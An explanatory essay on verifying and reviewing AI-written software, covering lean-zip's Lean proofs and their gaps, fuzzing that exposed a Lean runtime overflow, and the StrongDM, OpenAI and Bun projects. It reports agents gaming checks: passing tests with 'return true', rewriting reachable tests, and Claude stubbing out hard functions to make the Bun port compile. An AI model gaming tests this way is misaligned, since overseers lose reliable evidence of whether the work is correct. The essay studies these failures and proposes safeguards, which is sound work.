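Ten AI agents built lean-zip, and ten built Radix for de Moura. For the Move project, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore worked with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In its slides, the Lean team estimated that the same work would have taken five to six months without AI, which would make him four or five times as fast with it. Claude did the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, while Sergey had to find the new strategies himself. One of them, for reasoning about calls between functions, took two days.

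People who build Lean or like using it reported these successes, and none of their accounts gives a failure rate. Reported scores on mathematical benchmarks are not much more reliable. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, argue that pass rates combine three separate questions: whether the proof is genuine, whether the formal statement matches the problem, and whether the problem has any content.

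The improvement is still large. Galois' earlier *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code could complete many difficult steps but needed an expert to manage the project. By the summer of 2026, the largest remaining gap was in size. De Moura concedes that zlib, the library that lean-zip translates, is simpler than a database or a distributed system and has a clean written standard.

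### Reading the theorem about lean-zip

zlib is a compression library written in C and used in countless systems. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert it to Lean and prove the result correct. Pant reports 32,000 lines of proof. With shorter names, and with the size limit written as a power of two, the main theorem is:

```
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
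    (small : data.size < 2 ^ 30) :
    decompressSingle (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Its parts mean the following:

- `data : ByteArray` is any sequence of bytes, such as the contents of a file.
- `level : UInt8` is the compression level, which trades speed against size. The type allows any whole number from 0 to 255.
- `small` is a precondition. The data must be smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes, or 1 GiB.
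- `compress data level` is the compressed data. The function's full name in the project is `ZlibEncode.compress`.
- `decompressSingle (...)` is the result of decompressing it.
- `= .ok data` means that decompression succeeds and returns exactly the original bytes. A decompressor that returned an error would break the equation.

Nobody asked for the 1 GiB limit. Lean has to verify that a function finishes, and one way to guarantee this is to give the function a counter, called *fuel*, that drops at every step and stops the function at zero. A proof must show that the fuel lasts long enough. According to de Moura, the limit bounds this fuel, and the AI chose a number large enough to complete the proof. He thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

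The theorem guarantees nothing for a user who compresses 5 GB backups, because those files exceed its size limit. The code may still handle them correctly. But the plain-language requirement, that decompression returns the original, contains no limit, so a person who read only that sentence would not know that the proof leaves these files out.

De Moura's slides of 8 May 2026 still show this version. The Lean team's slides from June have another, again given here with shorter names:

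```
theorem round_trip_limit (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) (limit : Nat)
    (fits : data.size ≤ limit) :
    decompressSingle (compress data level) limit = .ok data
```

The program that calls the decompressor now chooses the limit, and the theorem covers data of any size up to it. A limit is useful because, without one, a tiny malicious file can expand until it fills the computer's memory. But the caller must now choose a large enough limit, and anyone who approved the first version has to read the theorem again.

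### A compressor that does nothing

Here is a complete compression library that satisfies the original theorem:

```
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data
def decompressSingle (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data
```

The compressor and decompressor both return their input unchanged. (`Except String ByteArray` means the result is either bytes or an error message.) The proof is a single word, `rfl`, which Lean accepts because the two sides are the same once it has filled in the definitions. The theorem doesn't require the output to be smaller than the input or to follow the zlib format.

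Nobody would ship this library, but a more plausible failure is another case of error propagation, in which an AI model misreads the standard and makes the same mistake in the code that writes files and the code that reads them. For instance, it might write the bits of each byte in the wrong order and read them back in that order. Every file would survive the round trip and the proof would be valid, but no other program could open the files.

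Other evidence is therefore needed to show that lean-zip follows the format. The project also proved round trips for gzip and for raw DEFLATE, the compression method inside both zlib and gzip, but these theorems have the same gap. The better evidence is that lean-zip passed zlib's test suite before the agents proved anything. The people who wrote that suite, like those who wrote Test262, had never seen the code it would be used to check. De Moura's essay claims that passing the suite confirmed that the two libraries behave equivalently, but no finite set of tests can support a claim that strong.

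Theorems can also help. *Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, a set of instructions for AI agents that seems to come from lean-zip but does not name its project, describes theorems about the exact bits that a DEFLATE compressor produces. It also describes a simple decoder that reads bit by bit, first one bit that marks the last block and then two bits for the block's type. If a proof shows that the fast code agrees with this decoder, which serves as a reference model, the reader has to compare only the decoder with the written standard.

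No proof can check that a formal specification matches the DEFLATE compression standard, because the standard is written in prose and has unclear passages. Senjak (2018) wrote a formal version of it in Coq, now called Rocq, and proved that decompressing his compressor's output returns the original data. He names the well-tested formalization of the standard as his main contribution, ahead of the proofs.

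### A theorem and three examples

Langley's Zstandard program shows how tests and a theorem can each cover what the other leaves out. Zstandard is a newer compression format whose decoder relies on a table. For each state, the table lists a symbol to output, a number of bits to read and a *baseline*, which the decoder adds to those bits to get its next state. The compressed file stores the symbols' probabilities instead of the table, and the decoder builds the table from them.

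The standard gives three worked examples of such tables, which Langley used as tests. Then several AI models each proved a theorem in four parts. If the function that builds the table returns one, then:

1. the table has the right number of states;
2. each symbol has the number of states that its probability calls for;
3. the next state is always a valid one;
4. for every symbol that can occur, and every possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

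A fast decoder relies on all of these properties, which in most languages a programmer could only state in a comment. But the theorem applies only if the function returns a table, so a function that never returns one satisfies it. A table with two rows swapped also satisfies it, because none of the four parts depends on a row's position. A decoder using that table would produce garbled output from ordinary Zstandard files. The three examples catch both errors, but only the theorem shows that the table is sound for every set of probabilities.

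The proof covers the table but not the rest of the decompressor. Langley's version runs ten times slower than the standard tool, and the models had to rewrite parts of his table-building code before they could prove anything about it. He warns that the effort may scale badly to larger systems. He and the models also tried to prove that fast machine code matched its Lean counterpart, but succeeded only with tiny functions. He did not publish the code, so others cannot check the result.

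### 106 million attempts to break lean-zip

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a Claude agent fuzzed lean-zip, meaning it ran the program on huge numbers of odd or damaged inputs to make it fail. The agent received the code without its theorems and documentation, so that it would not give up on code it knew to be verified, and without the project's links to the original C library. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib.

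In 105,823,818 runs, the agent found no memory errors in the code Lean had generated from the project, but it did find two bugs elsewhere.

The more serious bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that every Lean program uses to manage memory. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n*. A 64-bit number starts again from zero when it passes 2⁶⁴ − 1. The agent made a 156-byte ZIP file whose header gave the length of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1. The sum came to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read a practically unlimited amount into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. The bug affected every version of Lean. The release notes of 14 April (Lean, 2026) list a fix, which produces an out-of-memory error instead.

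The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which has no theorems about it. The parser took the length from the header without comparing it with the size of the file. A header that gave a length of several exabytes made the program try to allocate more memory than the computer had, and crash. The `unzip` tool checks the length first. The same check in lean-zip would have stopped the 156-byte file from reaching the faulty runtime code.

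The writer concludes that verification works where people apply it, but the experiment only partly supports this. The round-trip theorem covers data that lean-zip itself compressed, while fuzzers mostly supply damaged files, for which the theorem guarantees nothing. The lack of memory errors is probably due more to Lean itself than to the proofs, since Lean prevents most such errors in any program. The agent, which didn't know about the proofs, credited Lean's type system, and the unproved archive parser had no memory error of its own either. Fuzzing an unverified compressor written in Lean would have helped to separate the effect of the proofs from that of the language.

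### Earlier studies of verified software

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that its optimization steps preserve the meaning of a program. In a 2011 study, researchers generated random C programs with a tool called Csmith, compiled them with CompCert and several other compilers, and compared the results. They were looking for exactly the errors that CompCert's proofs exclude, and they found hundreds of bugs in the other compilers. In CompCert, they found none in the verified optimization steps and some in the front end, the unverified part that reads the source code.

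*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three research systems that run across several machines, including IronFleet. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers. None was in the protocols that had been proved correct. Most were at the border between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on false assumptions about the network, the disk or the operating system.

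The largest part of IronFleet's specification describes that border, so a reader who skips it to save time misses the part most likely to be wrong. Tests are also useful there. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool for the border that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

### What to check besides the theorem

A reader who has understood the theorem and seen the kernel accept it still has several things to check.

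1. The definitions that the theorem uses. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, shows that one line can make the plus sign mean multiplication. Lean then accepts the theorem `1 + 0 = 0`, and the standard checking tools raise no objection because the proof is valid for the new meaning. In the specification of `common`, a changed definition of `Nodup` could allow repeats in the same way.
2. The preconditions. Real inputs have to satisfy them, which a 5 GB backup does not under lean-zip's first theorem. Assumptions can also stand above the theorem instead of inside it. Rute (2025) warns that if these contradict one another, an AI model can prove anything from them, though he had rarely seen this happen.
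3. Placeholders. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and the file still compiles with a warning. Langley searched his proofs for it. The false Collatz disproof contained none, so this check is necessary but not sufficient.
4. Added axioms. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, and most proofs need only Lean's three standard ones. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof for which the command lists a fourth. It comes from `native_decide`, a shortcut that runs compiled code and accepts the answer, so a bug in the compiler can produce a false theorem.
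5. The code that actually runs. The theorem is about `ZlibEncode.compress`, but the examples in the March 2026 documentation of *lean-zip* call `Zlib.compress`, in a library that the same page introduces as a set of links to the C version. A user who copies the examples may be running C code to which the theorem does not apply. Amazon's Cedar has a similar gap between the proved Lean model and the Rust code that customers run, and about 100 million random comparisons a night narrow it without closing it.
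6. The unverified parts. The documentation of lean-zip lists two weaknesses itself. While the program unpacks an archive, an attacker on the same computer can redirect files to another folder, and the functions for very large data have no limit on their output. These parts need tests or a human reader.
7. The trusted base. For lean-zip, this includes the kernel, the compiler, the runtime, the operating system and the processor. A second kernel reduces the risk from the first, and Lean's *Comparator*, a tool for judging submitted proofs, can run one. It does nothing about a faulty runtime, because the kernel checks the proof and not the machine that later runs the program.

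Software can search for `sorry` and list the axioms in seconds, but a person who understands what the program is for has to check the definitions and preconditions. Experts can also miss flaws there. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* announces a bet that within a year someone will publish a flawed AI-written Lean proof that passes Comparator and withstands at least 48 hours of scrutiny by experienced Lean programmers. The flaw could be in Lean or in the statement of the theorem.

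## Projects that stopped reading the code, and the code that still needs reading

Proofs like lean-zip's are still rare. Most developers who have stopped reading their code rely on tests, comparison with older software and reviews by other AI models. Several have published accounts of how this works, and most of what outsiders know about the results comes from those accounts.

### StrongDM's rule against review

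StrongDM sells software that controls who can use which of a company's systems. According to *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), people on StrongDM's AI team may not write or review code. They write specifications and curate *scenarios*, which describe how a customer would use the product from start to finish.

The team turned to scenarios after ordinary tests failed. Agents passed narrow tests with code that only said `return true`, and an agent that can reach a test can also rewrite it. The team therefore often keeps scenarios outside the project's files. A language model judges each run, and the team measures:

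satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs of all scenarios

Measuring satisfaction as a fraction of runs suits products that contain a language model and behave differently each time, but it can hide a rare, serious failure. If one run in 1,000 wrongly gives a new employee access to the payroll system, satisfaction can still be 99.9%. Access rules need a separate check that fails if even one run breaks them.

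The product also depends on outside services such as Okta, which manages logins, and Slack. The agents built working imitations of six of them, and the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these without hitting the real services' limits. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software without even looking*, reports that the agents worked from public documentation and aimed for full compatibility with popular client libraries, the ready-made code other programs use to talk to each service. Those libraries come from outside the team, so they provide an independent check on the imitations, but only for the calls they make. If an imitation lacks some quirk of the real Okta, scenarios run against it will miss that quirk too.

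Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same kind of technology writes the code and judges it, so both can miss the same fault. The studies of errors that models share support this concern.

McCarthy gives no satisfaction scores, defect counts or record of incidents. Willison saw working demonstrations when he visited in October 2025, but neither he nor Stanford Law School tested the product. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI models. Willison puts that at $20,000 a month and finds the approach far less interesting at that price.

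### OpenAI's million lines

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product for which people wrote no code. In five months, three engineers and the coding agent Codex merged about 1,500 changes, and the project grew to about a million lines, including tests, tools and documentation. Changes averaged about 670 lines, so at 3.5 changes per engineer per day, each engineer would have had to review more than 2,300 lines a day.

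Human review was optional, and agents reviewed most changes. According to ZenML's later account, *Zero Human-Written Code*, the team also adopted "zero human code reviews" as a rule. The engineers put their effort into *linters*, programs that reject code that breaks set rules. These rules fix the order in which the program's layers may depend on each other, limit file sizes and set naming conventions.

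At first, the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop", because Codex copied poor patterns already in the code. Agents now look for such patterns regularly and propose small fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

The team also lets changes through quickly. When a test fails only some of the time, the engineers often rerun it instead of holding up the change. This is risky because a real fault that depends on timing also makes a test fail only some of the time.

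Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but there was no comparison group. Hundreds of OpenAI employees have used the product, so it evidently works well enough for them. Lopopolo says nobody knows how coherent such a program stays over years. An article on software writer Martin Fowler's site, also called *Harness Engineering*, takes the more cautious view that such a system should direct people's attention to where it matters most and need not remove them entirely.

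### The Bun port

Bun runs JavaScript programs and competes with the more established Node.js. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory errors caused many of its crashes. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Sumner, had a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translate the whole program into Rust, whose compiler rejects most such errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun.

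He kept the translation as close to the original as possible. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece, one copy wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults, seeing only the change and not the writer's reasoning. In one case, a reviewing copy caught code that compiled and looked plausible but freed a block of memory while another library was still using it.

Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so it could run unchanged on the Rust version. On Linux it has 60,624 tests with about 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port only after the whole suite passed on every platform, and he confirmed that the tests were running. At one stage, Claude got the code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and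 the problem stopped.

Sumner says he read a lot of the Bun port side by side with the Zig original and checked that the reviewing copies were catching real differences, though people often cite Bun as code that nobody read. He could not have read a million new lines closely in 11 days, so his review was partial.

### What came to light after the merge

Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. He explains four of them, and each came from a detail that the test suite had not covered:

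- In Zig, an `assert` runs the code inside it in every build. The Rust equivalent, `debug_assert!`, drops that code from the version that users receive. One such line did necessary work, so part of the development server stopped working for users but not in debug builds.
- Given text with an odd number of bytes in a format that uses pairs, the old program ignored the last byte. The new one crashed.
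- The old program could store 8.4 million long file names. The port had a temporary value in place of one size, which reduced the limit to 270,272, and real projects reached it.
- A function that colours text misread the colour marker that follows a package name and printed part of it, so the name `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr`.

Outsiders found another kind of fault, in how the new code handled memory. Two days after the merge, *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarised a bug report that the code failed Miri, a tool that detects forbidden memory operations in Rust. Rust programmers can switch off some of the compiler's checks inside blocks marked `unsafe`, but code outside those blocks is supposed to stay safe. Random Chaos explains that one function in the port broke this rule, because ordinary code could call it and end up reading memory that the program had already released.

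The fix proposed at the time was to mark the function itself as unsafe. That leaves the danger in place but forces each caller to take responsibility for it and makes the calls easy to find.

*Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a digest of changes to the project from 11 to 17 May, the week of the merge, lists patches for 36 security problems. Some of these problems may predate the port, because a faithful translation also copies faults. Since then, the team has completed 11 rounds of AI security review and now feeds generated inputs to Bun's parsers around the clock. This has led to about 15 fixes, which people review.

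Other outside evidence favours the port. Prisma, a database company, ran a script that had exposed a memory leak. The Zig version passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version stayed near 118 megabytes for 4,096 rounds. Willison found the names of 563 Rust files inside the released Claude Code program, which confirms that Anthropic uses the port in its own product. According to Bun's announcement of version 1.4, 1,517 more tests from Node.js's suite now pass, though that figure covers all the work since version 1.3.

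### Two small programs

In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes ShellSyntaxTree, a parser whose code he rarely reads. It splits shell commands into their parts. Netclaw, an AI assistant he also develops, uses those parts to decide whether a command matches a pattern the user has already approved, such as `git pull`. If the parser makes a mistake, Netclaw may run a command that nobody approved.

He gives three conditions for leaving the code unread:

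- **A narrow task.** The parser describes how a command is built. It doesn't judge whether the command is safe, and it refuses commands that are too complex to analyse.
- **Cheap checks.** It can process thousands of sample commands in under a minute, and the whole collection runs again after every change.
- **Quick feedback.** Stannard owns the program that uses the parser, so he sees its mistakes and adds them to the collection.

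He reads the guide for developers who use the parser and watches for unnecessary approval requests from Netclaw. He calls the checks "verification", but they are still only example tests, even with thousands of commands.

The feedback is also better at exposing harmless mistakes than dangerous ones. If the parser fails to recognise an approved command, Netclaw annoys the user by asking again. If it wrongly matches an unapproved one, the command runs without a prompt. Stannard looks for both kinds of mistake and says regressions occur, but gives no numbers. He thinks the vast majority of projects don't meet his conditions and that people should read most AI-written code.

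The programs in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* are smaller still. They simulate a bank with three customers and six accounts, using 106 lines for immediate transfers and 265 when scheduled transfers are included. The main rule is that a transfer must not change the total amount of money. An AI model proved from the specification that transfers follow this rule, and the program also checks the total before and after each one.

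The rule is useful but weak. A program that never transfers anything satisfies it, and so does one that sends the money to the wrong person. An AI-written formal version of the specification left out the requirement that the sender own the account being debited. The proof was still valid, because theft doesn't change the total. The author noticed the omission only by reading the specification.

He seems to have missed another gap. The specification doesn't forbid a transfer from an account to itself, and its rule gives that account two different new balances. Suppose an account holds €100 and sends itself €10. A program that looks up both balances first would write €90 for the sender, then €110 for the recipient, creating €10. The check on the total would catch this if someone tried such a transfer. The simulation probably did, because it chooses randomly among six accounts, so about one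 transfer in six is from an account to itself. But the list of cases to cover, which an AI model proposed and the author judged adequate, doesn't include such transfers.

The paper acknowledges that its proof covers the specification but not whether the code follows it. The author judged the programs correct by inspecting their output.

### What the stronger results share

The best-supported results come from projects that reproduced existing software. Bun had a large test suite and a working original. Claude's C compiler had GCC for comparison and established test suites, and lean-zip had zlib's tests. In each case, people had spent years establishing the correct behavior before the AI model wrote any code. Stannard's collection of real commands served a similar purpose, but he had to build it himself.

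These projects also had a clear end point, because a port is finished when it does what the original did. A new product has no original to match, and its users keep changing their minds. OpenAI's project is the main example of new software on this scale, and the main evidence that it works is that people inside the company use it.

Sumner, who supervised the work, also knew the program well. He had written the first version of Bun, spent three hours planning the translation with Claude, and watched the agents for most of the 11 days. A team that inherits an old program with few tests and no remaining author has none of these advantages. An architect interviewed in Stolze and Strässle's *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) thought his own team's methods would probably not work on older systems that had grown over time.

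### What specifications and tests leave unsaid

Even a correct specification usually describes only results. This version of `common` passes the two example tests, the property-based test and the runtime postcondition:

```
def common(a, b):
    send_to_server(a, b)
    return sorted(set(a) & set(b))
```

It also sends both lists to a stranger, and none of those checks tests for that. The table gives other versions that pass the same checks, with ways to detect or prevent each problem.

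| What is unsaid | A `common` that still passes | Automatic check | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions | Sends the lists elsewhere | Record network and file use during tests | Run it without network or file access |
| Time and memory | Compares every pair of numbers | Measure it on longer and longer lists | Stop it at a set limit |
| Who may use it | Gives anyone the result, although the lists are private | Call it as a user without permission | Check permission before the call |
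| Habits that users rely on | Returns the numbers in a new order | Compare old and new versions on real inputs | None |
| Ease of later changes | Repeats the same logic in five places | Linters, limits on size and dependencies | None |

Restrictions are stronger than tests where they apply. The function above might send the lists only on Sundays, or only when a list contains a certain number, and a test could easily miss that. A *sandbox*, an environment that limits what a program can reach, blocks the connection whenever the code tries to make it. The Haskell signature for `common` has a similar effect, because an ordinary function with that signature can't use the network.

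A sandbox can't block access that the program needs. Bun, for example, has to open files and network connections because the programs it runs depend on them. The usual solution is to put that access in a small part of the program and restrict the rest. A person then reads the small part.

Time limits are easy to add once someone has chosen a number. Lopopolo's team gives Codex requirements such as starting a service in under 800 milliseconds, and the agent can measure the result itself. The version of `common` that compares every pair needs up to a trillion comparisons for two lists of a million numbers, which would take nearly three hours at 100 million comparisons a second. A test can catch this with much smaller lists, because doubling both lengths makes the slow version take about four times as long.

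Behaviour that users rely on is harder to check because nobody wrote it down. Bun's old program ignored an odd final byte, and people's files depended on that. Comparing the new version with the old one reveals such differences only if the inputs include the right case, and somebody must then decide which behaviour to keep. One of Bun's tests expected an error for a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version used less memory for each level and read the file correctly, so the test failed even though the new behaviour was better.

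This problem recurs if a team treats code as disposable and regenerates it from the specification. Each new version may change anything the specification leaves open, including details users depend on.

Linters can enforce rules about layers and naming, but they can't check whether a design makes sense. Stolze and Strässle interviewed five practitioners, one of whom later became a co-author, and surveyed 50 graduates of their Swiss university. Three of the five practitioners described code that worked but was hard to explain or maintain. An engineering manager said that AI-written changes had piled up on one project for several months without enough review. When the design faults became visible, the team had to rebuild a substantial feature from scratch.

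The evidence on this point is mixed. Stolze and Strässle also cite an experiment with 151 professional developers that found no significant difference in how easily others could extend code written with and without AI help. Because the experiment tested AI assistance, it doesn't show how well people can maintain code that no one has read.

### Deciding what a person still reads

One interviewee estimated that reviewing a program by hand takes three to four times as long as having an AI model generate it. If people can't read all the code, they need a rule for choosing what to read. No study has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step addresses a failure described in the studies and projects so far.

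1. **Read the whole specification.** This includes its preconditions and definitions. For each row of the table above, decide whether the specification needs a line, such as "must not use the network" or "returns numbers in ascending order". Monperrus recommends having two models implement the specification independently. If the two programs behave differently, the specification is ambiguous.
2. **Read the expected answers that matter.** These are the answers for ambiguous inputs, for limits such as empty lists, and for requests that the program should refuse.
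3. **Read every change to the tests.** A program can block any change that deletes, skips or loosens an approved test until a person accepts it. This stops agents from rewriting tests to match their code.
4. **Read the code at trust boundaries.** A trust boundary is a place where data or requests enter from a source the program shouldn't trust, or where the program uses its own powers. Examples are permission checks, payments, passwords, network calls and changes to a live database. Software can find many of these places by searching.
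5. **Read the code that no check covers.** Coverage tools list the lines that no test runs. Lines that run in debug builds but are missing from the released version belong here too, such as the code inside Bun's `debug_assert!`. So do comments that admit to a shortcut. The code that lowered Bun's limit on file names carried a comment calling the number a stand-in.
6. **Read a random sample of the rest.** The sample shows how many faults the other steps miss.

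In Bun, the `unsafe` keyword marks much of the code for step 4. About 27,000 of the 780,000 Rust lines are inside unsafe blocks, so a reviewer who reads only those reads one line in 29. But the faulty function that outsiders found shows that the reviewer also has to check whether any ordinary, safe code could misuse the function around a block. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI model wrote, applies this standard, counting one of its 13,365 unsafe places as fixed only if safe code can't cause forbidden behaviour in the released version.

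Step 6 needs some arithmetic. Suppose a share *s* of changes contains a serious fault, and a reader notices such a fault with probability *q*. The chance of finding at least one fault in *n* randomly chosen changes is:

1 − (1 − *sq*)ⁿ

If 5% of changes are faulty and a reader notices half of the faults, the reader needs to read 119 changes to have a 95% chance of finding a fault. Lopopolo's team merged about ten changes a day. At that rate, a team that read one change in ten would take nearly four months to read 119. By then it would have merged about 1,190 changes, about 60 of them faulty, and the reader would have found about three. A team can therefore use sampling to learn whether its other checks are working, but sampling alone catches few faults.

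Each fault a reader finds should become an automatic check if possible. One interviewee said, "If a rule is relevant, it must be enforced through linting". Sumner did something similar when he changed his agents' instructions instead of correcting their code by hand.

How much of the code people read should also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. The architect whom Stolze and Strässle interviewed said that perhaps nobody needs to understand the code of a short-lived design prototype, but that someone must understand every statement of a database migration, which moves or restructures stored data and can destroy it.

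### Who answers for unread code

Stanford Law School's comment on StrongDM raises the question of who is liable if an access system fails because of an error that no person ever saw. It could be the engineers who designed the process, the company that supplied the AI model or the company that sold the product. The comment adds that buyers have no standard for judging a statement such as "agents wrote it and other agents tested it", and that sellers still use disclaimers drafted for software that people had reviewed. It cites no court case, so it is unclear how courts would divide the blame.

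It also predicts that when unread software fails, nobody will know why. The Bun port is a counterexample so far, since the team found and fixed the causes of all 19 known faults. But Bun's developers knew the original program and could compare the two versions. A team that had never read any version of its program would have a harder time finding the causes.

Some reviewers already worry about who is responsible for AI-written code. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29.3% of practitioners said unclear ownership was among the things that most often made them pause a review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written change. If they were still unsure about part of a change and had no time to check it, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% a human-written one. In Stolze and Strässle's survey, 8 of the 50 respondents said responsibility had become more diffuse.

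A team can deal with part of this by naming one person who approves each release and recording what that person read, which checks ran and what no one examined. The record should also include the AI model's version and a full log of its work. Monperrus recommends both because someone who tampered with the model, or the computer it runs on, could put the same hidden fault into every program it generates.
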